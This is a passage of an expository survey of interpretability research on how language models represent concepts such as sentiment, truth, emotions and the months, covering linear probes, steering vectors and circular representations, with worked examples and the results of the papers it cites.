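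In a harder test on ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens from web pages that fell in the most extreme 0.1% at either end of the direction and had GPT-4 label their sentiment. The labels matched the tokens' end of the direction for 78% to 89% of them, depending on how the direction had been estimated. The words in the middle were mostly neutral rather than mildly positive or negative, so this experiment is better evidence for two poles than for a graded scale.

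Negation moves a word's activation along the same line. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts on the negative side in the first layer of GPT-2 small and crosses to the positive side by the tenth. Of 27 such examples, 89% crossed over when the direction was the difference of means.

To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and swapped only one component of the activation. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the sentiment direction and $x'$ is the activation from the other prompt, the swap is

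$$x \leftarrow x + (u \cdot x' - u \cdot x)\,u.$$

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. The table shows how often it reversed Pythia 1.4B's prediction on the template and on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| What the swap replaced | Verdicts reversed, template | Verdicts reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 100% | 54% |
| Trained plane | 96% | 49% |
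| Trained three-dimensional subspace | 96% | 39% |
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
| Linear probe | 86% | 17% |
| Random direction | 0% | 1% |

Swapping the plane or the three-dimensional subspace tests directly whether one dimension is enough. If sentiment needed more than one, swapping a larger part of the activation should have reversed more verdicts. It reversed fewer, perhaps because the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the template. The results on real reviews support a single direction less strongly. The difference of means rarely reversed a verdict there, and the trained direction had the advantage of being optimised for this task.

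Deleting the component along the direction had a larger effect, removing 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the real reviews. With that loss, a model that starts at 90% on an evenly balanced task would fall to about 60%. Nearly half of the loss came from deleting the component at commas alone, because the model also stores the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation.

Political outlook may be a similar case. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein) reports that three open models represent liberal and conservative perspectives linearly, with similar perspectives represented closer together.

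### Truth and the word "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction separates true from false statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Bürger and colleagues (2024) then found that negated statements require a second dimension. Negation changes the direction that leads from false to true, whereas it moves sentiment along the same line.

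An example with invented coordinates shows how this happens. Suppose the activations are as follows:

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | $(1, 1.5)$ |
| Paris is in Italy | false | $(-1, -1.5)$ |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | $(1, -1.5)$ |
| Paris is not in France | false | $(-1, 1.5)$ |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is $(2, 3)$. Its dot product with "Paris is not in Italy" is $2 - 4.5 = -2.5$, so a probe along this direction labels that true statement false, and it mislabels the other negated statement too. A probe fitted to all four statements can classify them all correctly using only the first coordinate. Truth therefore has a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, but a researcher who fits a probe only to affirmative statements will miss it.

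The second coordinate is positive when the statement would be true without the "not", so it could simply reflect whether "Paris" and the country belong together.

### Truth over a conversation

Mixing affirmative and negated examples solves the problem only for contexts that the researcher thought to include. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They appended each possible answer in turn and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then gave every answer $a$ to a question $q$ a factuality score $\phi(q, a)$, which they summarised as

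$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that, on balance, the true answers lie further towards the "false" end of the direction than the false ones do.

A short prompt was enough to turn the margin negative. The user announced that it was "opposite day", and two wrong answers followed as examples. Perhaps the probe had found the direction for the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together.

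The new direction still failed in longer role play. The researchers replayed two scripted conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 99% to 95% on the science questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions. In a scripted debate between two models, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 hardly changed in either conversation.

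Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. If so, the direction might represent "true according to the current character", which would make it stable but mislabeled. But for ordinary factuality, the direction from a false answer to a true one reverses between the start and end of the conversation. Steering was also unreliable, sometimes having opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The evidence covers only a few conversations. The researchers also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not test whether the factuality direction influences what the model answers.

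### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Sentiment and truth are only two cases, and researchers may be more likely to write up concepts for which a single direction works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each behaviour has a set of two-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and one of the two answers shows the behaviour. The paper computes each steering vector from 250 questions, as the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer, and tests it on another 500.

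Each of these concepts has exactly two values, yet the results varied widely. Steering moved 3% of samples the wrong way for the most reliable behaviour and 50%, the rate expected by chance, for the least reliable.

One predictor of success is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the line through their centroids. The measure is the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

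where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean positions of the two groups on the line, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut halfway between the means classifies 98% of samples correctly when $d'$ is 4, but only 69% when $d'$ is 1. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

The other predictor is agreement between the difference vectors of individual questions, which goes along with a high $d'$. The lengths of the vectors give a rough estimate of this agreement. If all the individual differences have length $L$ and their average, the steering vector, has length $s$, then the average cosine between an individual difference and the steering vector is $s/L$. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times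 as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied little within a dataset, so the average cosines must have been around 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The differences are therefore far from parallel even for the most steerable behaviours, though some of the disagreement may come from the question format, since each difference also includes the change from one answer letter to the other.

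Seven ways of prompting the model gave quite different steering vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt were mostly hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents these behaviours, not from the quality of the training examples.

The badly steered behaviours might have a good direction that the difference of means misses, but there is only very weak evidence for this. For one behaviour, a linear probe completely separated the two kinds of answer even though they overlapped along the difference-of-means line. However, the probe was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on, and these were few enough that it could have separated them whatever their labels.

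### Twenty-four concepts read through the output layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a different predictor on 24 two-valued concepts in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The concepts had matching templates, about 22 prompts per value and single-token answers. These controls mattered because an earlier comparison of more varied tasks had found no significant relationship.

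Billa's measure, linear accessibility, needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the activation at an intermediate layer, as if that activation came from the last layer. A layer's accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct token then scores highest in the whole vocabulary. Billa compared each concept's peak accessibility with the largest rise in the target token's probability that steering could produce at any layer.

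The rank correlation between accessibility and steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was high partly because concepts with no accessibility also showed no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, it was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B.

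Many two-valued concepts could not be steered. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in a separate comparison of model sizes, steering worked for 9 of 23 concepts, compared with 5 in the smallest. Decodability did not predict whether steering would work either, since a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

The measure works because the output step is roughly linear, so steering succeeds if that step turns the added vector into a high score for the target token. Accessibility therefore mainly tests whether a concept aligns with the model's output vectors. It also requires consistency across prompts, since the model uses the same output vectors for all of them.

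Two concepts did not fit the pattern. For odd and even numbers, accessibility was 0.27, but steering raised the probability of the target by only 0.3 percentage points because the difference of means did not point towards the word "odd". Gender had an accessibility of 0.50 but gained just 1.2 points. Billa attributes this small gain to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for an increase. That explanation is incomplete, because the probability could still have risen by about 60 points.

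Refusal, meaning whether a chat model declines a request, is another two-valued concept for which researchers have reported a single direction, as Billa notes.

All 60 concepts in these two comparisons have two values, so having two values cannot explain why some steer well and others fail. Agreement across contexts explains part of the difference, but one has to measure it in the model first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* states a long-term goal of predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour.

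### Interference as a rival explanation

Steering might also fail for a concept that does have a single direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that every concept has a fixed direction, but not that unrelated concepts can always be orthogonal. A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions cannot be orthogonal.

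Consider a single prompt, and let $v$ be the difference between its activation and the activation for a fluent output that expresses the target concept. Gao and colleagues write this difference as a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i.$$

Each term has a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it. The terms add up to $v$, so the perpendicular parts must cancel. The "cylinder" has $v$ as its axis, with the perpendicular parts spread around it. Gao and colleagues simplify the picture by keeping only two perpendicular dimensions, which form a plane across the cylinder.

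A steering vector averaged over many prompts won't exactly match the axis for any particular prompt. If the mismatch points into some sectors of the plane, it reinforces the target concept and steering takes effect early, but in other sectors it reinforces competing concepts and steering takes effect late or not at all.

We cannot tell from the difference vector which sectors are favourable, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same vector. Suppose three concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The difference $(1, 1)$ could consist of one unit each of the first two, or of 1.41 units of the third. Gao and colleagues conclude that one can predict a concept's average response to steering, but cannot reliably predict how an individual prompt will respond.

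They tested this on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vector made the concept appear later but kept the text coherent for longer, as they had predicted. Prompts with similar difference vectors did not respond at similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034).

This result and the finding that agreement between difference vectors predicts steerability can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues compare individual prompts within a concept, while the steerability finding compares whole behaviours with one another. Gao and colleagues also cite work in which separation between the two groups did not consistently predict steering.

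Their evidence for the cylinder itself is less convincing. They optimised a series of steering vectors for one prompt and took the direction in which these varied most as the cylinder's axis. But each optimisation started from a multiple of the prompt's own difference vector, which made a dominant axis likely. A correlation near zero could also come from noisy measurements, since another language model judged whether the concept had appeared. Still, because of interference, unreliable steering does not prove that a concept lacks a single direction.

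### Antonyms that overlap

Concepts can overlap for systematic reasons. In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales between two antonyms, such as soft-hard or kind-cruel, a method called the semantic differential. They found that ratings on dozens of scales largely reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

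In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same pattern in the input vectors of Gemma 3, which represent tokens before the first layer processes them. The results may not apply to activations in later layers. They estimated a direction for each of 28 scales by averaging the vector differences of ten antonym pairs, then measured where 301 words fell along it. The words' positions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

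Three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three dimensions would capture about 11%. The first dimension was evaluation in all three model sizes. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, and bland-savoury was among its strongest scales. The third roughly matched activity.

There are more than three directions. About half of the variance lies outside the three shared dimensions, and the directions of the scales overlap much less than the positions of the words. Many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, and many others between 0.1 and 0.3. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

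Even this much overlap affects the model's answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated winter as kinder. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

The causal inner product is meant to remove such overlaps, since a thing can be soft and cruel or hard and kind. But when Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the space as Park and colleagues propose, the correlation between word positions and human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap reflects how people associate ideas, and that removing it distorts the concepts.

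The sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia may well be the shared evaluation dimension rather than a direction specific to sentiment. Researchers fitted it to words such as "incredible" and "horrible", which differ in general goodness as much as in the sentiment of a review.

### Emotion

Emotion has a bipolar component but is probably not bipolar as a whole. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to excited. In James Russell's 1980 circumplex model, emotions form a circle in the plane of these two dimensions.

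Engels and colleagues would call emotion reducible if valence and arousal vary independently across the whole plane they define, and irreducible if emotions lie only on a circle in that plane. Valence can have its own direction in either case.

*Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) compares the distances between emotions in several models' sentence embeddings with the distances on a circle of twelve emotions. A sentence embedding is a single vector that summarises a text. Before any additional training, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.52 in two models built for embeddings, and 0.22 in Llama 3.2 3B.

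Valence alone could produce these correlations, so they are not evidence of a circle. The target distance between two emotions is the number of steps between them on the circle, plus 4 if one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. For an idealised circle with six pleasant and six unpleasant emotions, a model that only sorted them into those two clusters would reach a correlation of 0.90.

Yamauchi and Aizawa also trained an added layer to arrange the emotions in a circle. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.76 but made the emotions harder to tell apart. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, they scored how well clusters of texts matched the emotion labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The better of two circular versions scored 0.66, while training that only pushed different emotions apart scored up to 0.76. Neighbouring emotions are only 30 degrees apart when twelve are spaced evenly round a circle,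 whereas a space with many dimensions has room for all twelve at right angles to each other.

Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect the model's behaviour. As with the weekdays, having a direction for each emotion does not determine how many dimensions emotion as a whole occupies.

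## Why do weekdays and months form a circle?

The evidence for a circle is much stronger for weekdays and months than for emotions. The circle may form because models need it for calendar arithmetic, where seven days after Monday is Monday again. It may instead reflect how often the names of days or months appear near each other in text. The experiments so far favour the second explanation.

### Finding circles without labels

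Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Two dictionary vectors could describe a feature that fills a plane, but nearly every activation would then need both. Training penalises using many vectors at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn a family of vectors in the plane instead. These vectors point in similar directions, so a researcher can find the plane by grouping dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity.

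Engels and colleagues sorted the dictionary for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and tested how close each was to being reducible. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, projected them onto planes, and computed two scores. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much knowing one helps predict the other), minimised over all rotations of the plane. It is high if no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band, which is high for a mixture. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. In a ranking that combined both scores, the clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months came 9th, 15th and 28th.

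These ranks are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers had already picked out the three clusters by eye, and a different way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th. The researchers also do not know whether the other high-scoring clusters represent anything recognisable. But the same method also found days and months in calendar order in Mistral 7B, so the circles are not unique to GPT-2.

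The full shape is closer to a cone than a circle, because the radius varies with how strongly the feature is present. The days sit at seven separate points around the cone, but the model can use the space between them. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" moves the activation from Monday towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moves it towards Sunday.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

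Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does about as well as random guessing, which would get 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. So a model can form the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

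In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle at the token for the day or month. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation to the right point on a circle, then moved the activation to another day's point. They also set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from the rest of the activation. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

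A fitted probe might pick out a plane that works only because of the fitting, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 for the fitted one. When they reused both planes in layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03.

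These interventions show that later layers read the day from its position on the circle, but not how the model then adds two days to it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition rather than rotating the point around the circle, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic appear to do. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

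The timing is evidence against rotation. Llama combines the month and the number at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32, and the answer can be found there immediately afterwards. The possible answers do not form a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

Moving results between tasks gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues found a subspace of 8 to 16 dimensions that holds the result of each kind of question, and copied its contents from one prompt to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". These copies worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases and never named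 a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, though both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month number from 1 to 12.

The model's mistakes fit this account too. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% of them when the sum was between 13 and 24. December is no different from any other point on a circle, so a model that computed the answer by rotation would be just as accurate after passing it.

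Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Questions about months, weekdays and hours rely on neurons from the same set. Together, the 28 neurons place the sum on several circles at once, with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 5 and 10. These circles, rather than the circle of twelve months, help with the calculation. The numbers 14 and 24, for example, share a point on the circle with period 10. The feature with period 2 shrinks to a line, with odd numbers at one end and even numbers at the other.

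The two sets of findings are compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened at the name of the day, before the model copies that information to the end of the prompt, while Feucht and colleagues studied the later step in which the model combines the day with the number. Together, the findings support only part of the original claim, that the circle encodes which day or month the question mentions and, later, the answer. The evidence against rotation comes only from one model counting forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how 14 becomes February. Their account of weekdays is also untidy, because in some experiments Monday behaved like the number 5 rather than 1.

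### From the calendar to a circle

The statistics of text may explain the circle if arithmetic does not. As with gender, the dot product of two words' vectors should match the logarithm of how often the words appear together relative to chance. Karkada and colleagues worked out what this implies for words that belong to a cycle.

Karkada and colleagues' main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are. By this measure, January and March should appear together as often as June and August. They found that this is nearly true of Wikipedia. They present the check for months but not for weekdays, where the difference between working days and weekends might disturb the pattern.

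Four seasons are enough to show how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose the figure is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

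To find word vectors whose dot products match the table, we need its eigenvectors, the patterns that $M$ only stretches. One of them is $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by $M$ gives $(0.9, 0, -0.9, 0)$, so its eigenvalue, the factor by which $M$ stretches it, is 0.9. The pattern $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue because the table looks the same if we start the year one season later.

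Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of the word vectors. These two eigenvectors put winter at $(0.67, 0)$, spring at $(0, 0.67)$, summer at $(-0.67, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -0.67)$, so the seasons lie on a circle. Both coordinates account for the same amount of variance, so neither can be dropped.

Of the two remaining eigenvectors, the constant pattern $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ moves all four words equally, so it does not affect their arrangement. The alternating pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has an eigenvalue of 0.3 and adds a third coordinate, which slightly raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn. The three non-constant eigenvalues add up to 2.1, so the circle accounts for 86% of the variance between the seasons and the best single line for 43%.

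The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Let $c_r$ be the figure for two words $r$ steps apart in a cycle of $L$ words. The eigenvectors are waves that complete $n$ full periods per cycle, and each wave comes in a cosine version and a sine version, $\cos(2\pi n j/L)$ and $\sin(2\pi n j/L)$ for word $j$. Both versions have the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_n = \sum_{r=0}^{L-1} c_r \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n r}{L}\right).$$

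The two waves in a pair must be equally strong, because shifting the starting point of the cycle turns one into the other without changing the table. Any line through the pair's plane therefore captures exactly half of the pair's variance. With an odd number of words, such as the seven weekdays, every non-constant wave belongs to a pair, so under exact translation symmetry a single line can capture at most 50% of the total variance, whatever the values of $c_r$. With an even number, the alternating pattern is unpaired, but it is weak when nearby words appear together most.

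### How much of a cycle fits on one line?

The circle reaches the 50% limit only if the slowest wave is the only one present. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. They measure position on a scale from −1 to 1 around the cycle and write the decay as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, adding up the contributions from going round the cycle in both directions and more than once. For a cycle with very many words, the strength of each wave is then

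$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}.$$

For a width of $\sigma = 0.5$, a quarter of the cycle (three months of a year), the first three strengths are 0.288, 0.092 and 0.043, and the whole series adds up to 0.537. Every wave appears twice, as a sine and as a cosine, so the leading pair accounts for $0.288/0.537 = 54\%$ of the variance, and the best single line accounts for half of that, 27%.

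For a cycle of $L$ words, the strengths are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2q\cos(2\pi n/L) + q^2}, \qquad q = e^{-2/(\sigma L)},$$

where $q$ is the factor by which the exponential shrinks with each step. The table gives the shares for the same width.

| Words in the cycle | Share of the leading pair | Share of the best single line |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 30% |
| 12 | 56% | 28% |
| Very many | 54% | 27% |

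These percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured in a model. For seven words, the best line's share ranges from 17% to 33%, depending on the width. The 17% is the share for a regular simplex, which the words approach when the decay is so steep that even neighbours rarely appear together.

A plot of the two leading directions can show a circle and still leave out nearly half of the variance. Most of the rest lies in higher-frequency waves, which bend the circle out of its plane. Karkada and colleagues show that in three dimensions the months form a saddle, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. They also treated each of the 365 dates as a separate word, and the resulting curves had the predicted shapes.

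The months depart from the exponential curve in one respect, the figure for a month with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that this adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so the circle still comes first. But it changes each dimension's share of the variance. If the figure is higher than the curve predicts, the extra variance spreads evenly over all dimensions and the best line captures less than the table suggests.

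The proofs apply only to word vectors, but the activations of Gemma 2 2B for the twelve months closely resemble the prediction. The main exception is May, which is also a common verb. May lies off the circle in word vectors and in a language model given the word alone. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model resolves the word's meaning.

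### Deleting every pair of months

Word vectors can place the months in a circle even without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia appear together, set every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the entries that had been replaced.

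The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears near "December" more often than near "August". Months that appear near similar words get similar vectors even if the months never appear together, just as the gender direction survives the deletion of pairs like "king" and "queen".

Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

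$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is a bump centred on zero. If two words are otherwise independent, how often they appear together depends only on the gap between their favourite times. Translation symmetry then follows for all seasonal words, without being assumed separately.

The model also explains why the deletion does so little harm. With 1,000 seasonal words, the table of seasonal pairs has a million entries, and the deletion changes at most 144 of them. The yearly wave gets stronger in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the deletion stays the same size. Limiting the number of dimensions also helps, because the vectors then keep the strongest patterns in the table and lose small irregularities such as the deleted block. Vectors with one dimension per vocabulary word could reproduce the deletion as well.

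Karkada and colleagues still recovered the circle of months after reducing the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any information about pairs of months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. So the circle depends on how the months relate to seasonal vocabulary in general.

The same theory also allows concepts with a single direction. Suppose every word has both a time of year and some two-valued attributes, such as male or female, and these independently affect which words appear near it. Their contributions to the logarithm then add, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the seasonal circle lies at right angles to the directions for the attributes. One network can therefore contain both shapes, and the form of the co-occurrence table determines each concept's shape.

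### Rings created by a prompt

The months of the year are cyclic in both their meaning and their statistics, so ordinary text can't show which of the two produces the circle. One way to find out is to make words appear in a cyclic pattern unrelated to their meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025; not the group that proposed the causal inner product) did this within the prompt, without further training.

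In one experiment, researchers arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" in a ring and filled a long prompt with randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. In another version, they placed the words on a square grid and wrote out a random walk, in which each word is next to the one before it on the grid. They then averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each word over the most recent part of the prompt. As the prompt grew longer, the averages formed the ring or grid used to generate the prompt. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring used for the prompt.

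A ring is a very simple case of translation symmetry, since two words appear next to each other if they are one step apart and not otherwise. To measure how well the activations fit such a pattern, Park, Lee and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the prompt got longer. Park, Lee and colleagues prove that if the activations minimise this energy without collapsing to a single point or a line, their two leading directions are the smoothest non-constant patterns on the ring, one sine and one cosine. Karkada and colleagues derive the same pair from text.

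The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Park, Lee and colleagues took this to suggest that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation for the grid. The model can solve the task by looking up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. It does this with two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between tokens. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use those copies to find the word that followed.

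The post tested this by switching heads off. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. This fell to about 40% without the top 32 induction heads and to about 30% without the top 32 previous-token heads, but stayed near 85% when 32 random heads were off. The grid disappeared without the previous-token heads but survived without the induction heads, so the model can have the grid and still do badly at the task.

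That suggests the grid arises because copying information from the previous word, which is always a neighbour, mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours. In the post, each word started with a random vector, and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors once was enough to make a grid appear.

The same step also produces a ring. Suppose ten words start with vectors of equal length at right angles, as random vectors in 4,096 dimensions nearly are. After the step, a wave with $n$ periods round the ring has a strength of $(1 + \cos(2\pi n/10))^2$. The pair of waves with $n = 1$ then accounts for 60% of the variance and the best single line for 30%, close to the shares calculated for weekdays.

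The explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. The post also covers only the grid task, and real heads transform the information they copy. But other evidence also suggests that the model makes little use of the shape. According to the post, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to use such arrangements for further spatial reasoning.

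These experiments show that words can form a ring simply by appearing next to each other in a cyclic pattern, even if their meanings are not cyclic. Meaning can still matter in ordinary text, where the months have seasonal neighbours because they are times of year. A prompt also does not easily erase what a model has learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues also placed the seven weekdays on a ring in shuffled order. With enough examples, the model learned to predict the shuffled neighbours. The calendar ring stayed in the two leading directions and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so the weekdays took up at least four dimensions in that prompt.

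## Do ordered quantities lie on a straight line?

Ordered quantities such as dates, temperatures and populations often lie on a curve, but a linear probe can read their values almost as well as it could from a straight line. Among concepts with more than two values, these quantities seem the best candidates for a straight line because they have an order but don't wrap around, unlike calendar cycles, which form a circle. The first studies appeared to confirm that they lie on a straight line, and later work found the curve.

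### Early evidence for a line

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and artworks through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear probes to the activation at the last token of each name. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.91 on held-out names. The $R^2$ was 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, but only 0.36 for the coordinates of places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

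Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a more flexible probe, a neural network with 256 hidden units. It barely improved on the linear probe, reaching 0.93 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures. They took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that both are linearly decodable.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, went on to steer such quantities. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They also asked for death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes. They then predicted the model's own answers from its activations using partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the few directions that vary most closely with a target. Seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

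Pushing an activation along one of these directions changed the answer in a consistent order. The model correctly answered 1902 when asked for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As the push grew stronger, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012.

This is weaker evidence for a single direction than it sounds, because Heinzerling and Inui use "direction" for any subspace with few dimensions. The models needed two to three dimensions to reach 80% of the maximum $R^2$, and two to six to reach 95%. In the Popper example, pushing along any of five of the six leading directions shifted the birth year fairly consistently, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.98 between the strength of the push and the answer. That is easier to explain if birth year occupies several dimensions, though the five directions might also each run partly along the same line.

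The answers also changed in jumps. When the researchers raised the population of Zittau, a small German town, the answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The last two figures are roughly the populations of India and the world, so the model may have been switching between familiar figures rather than changing its answer gradually.

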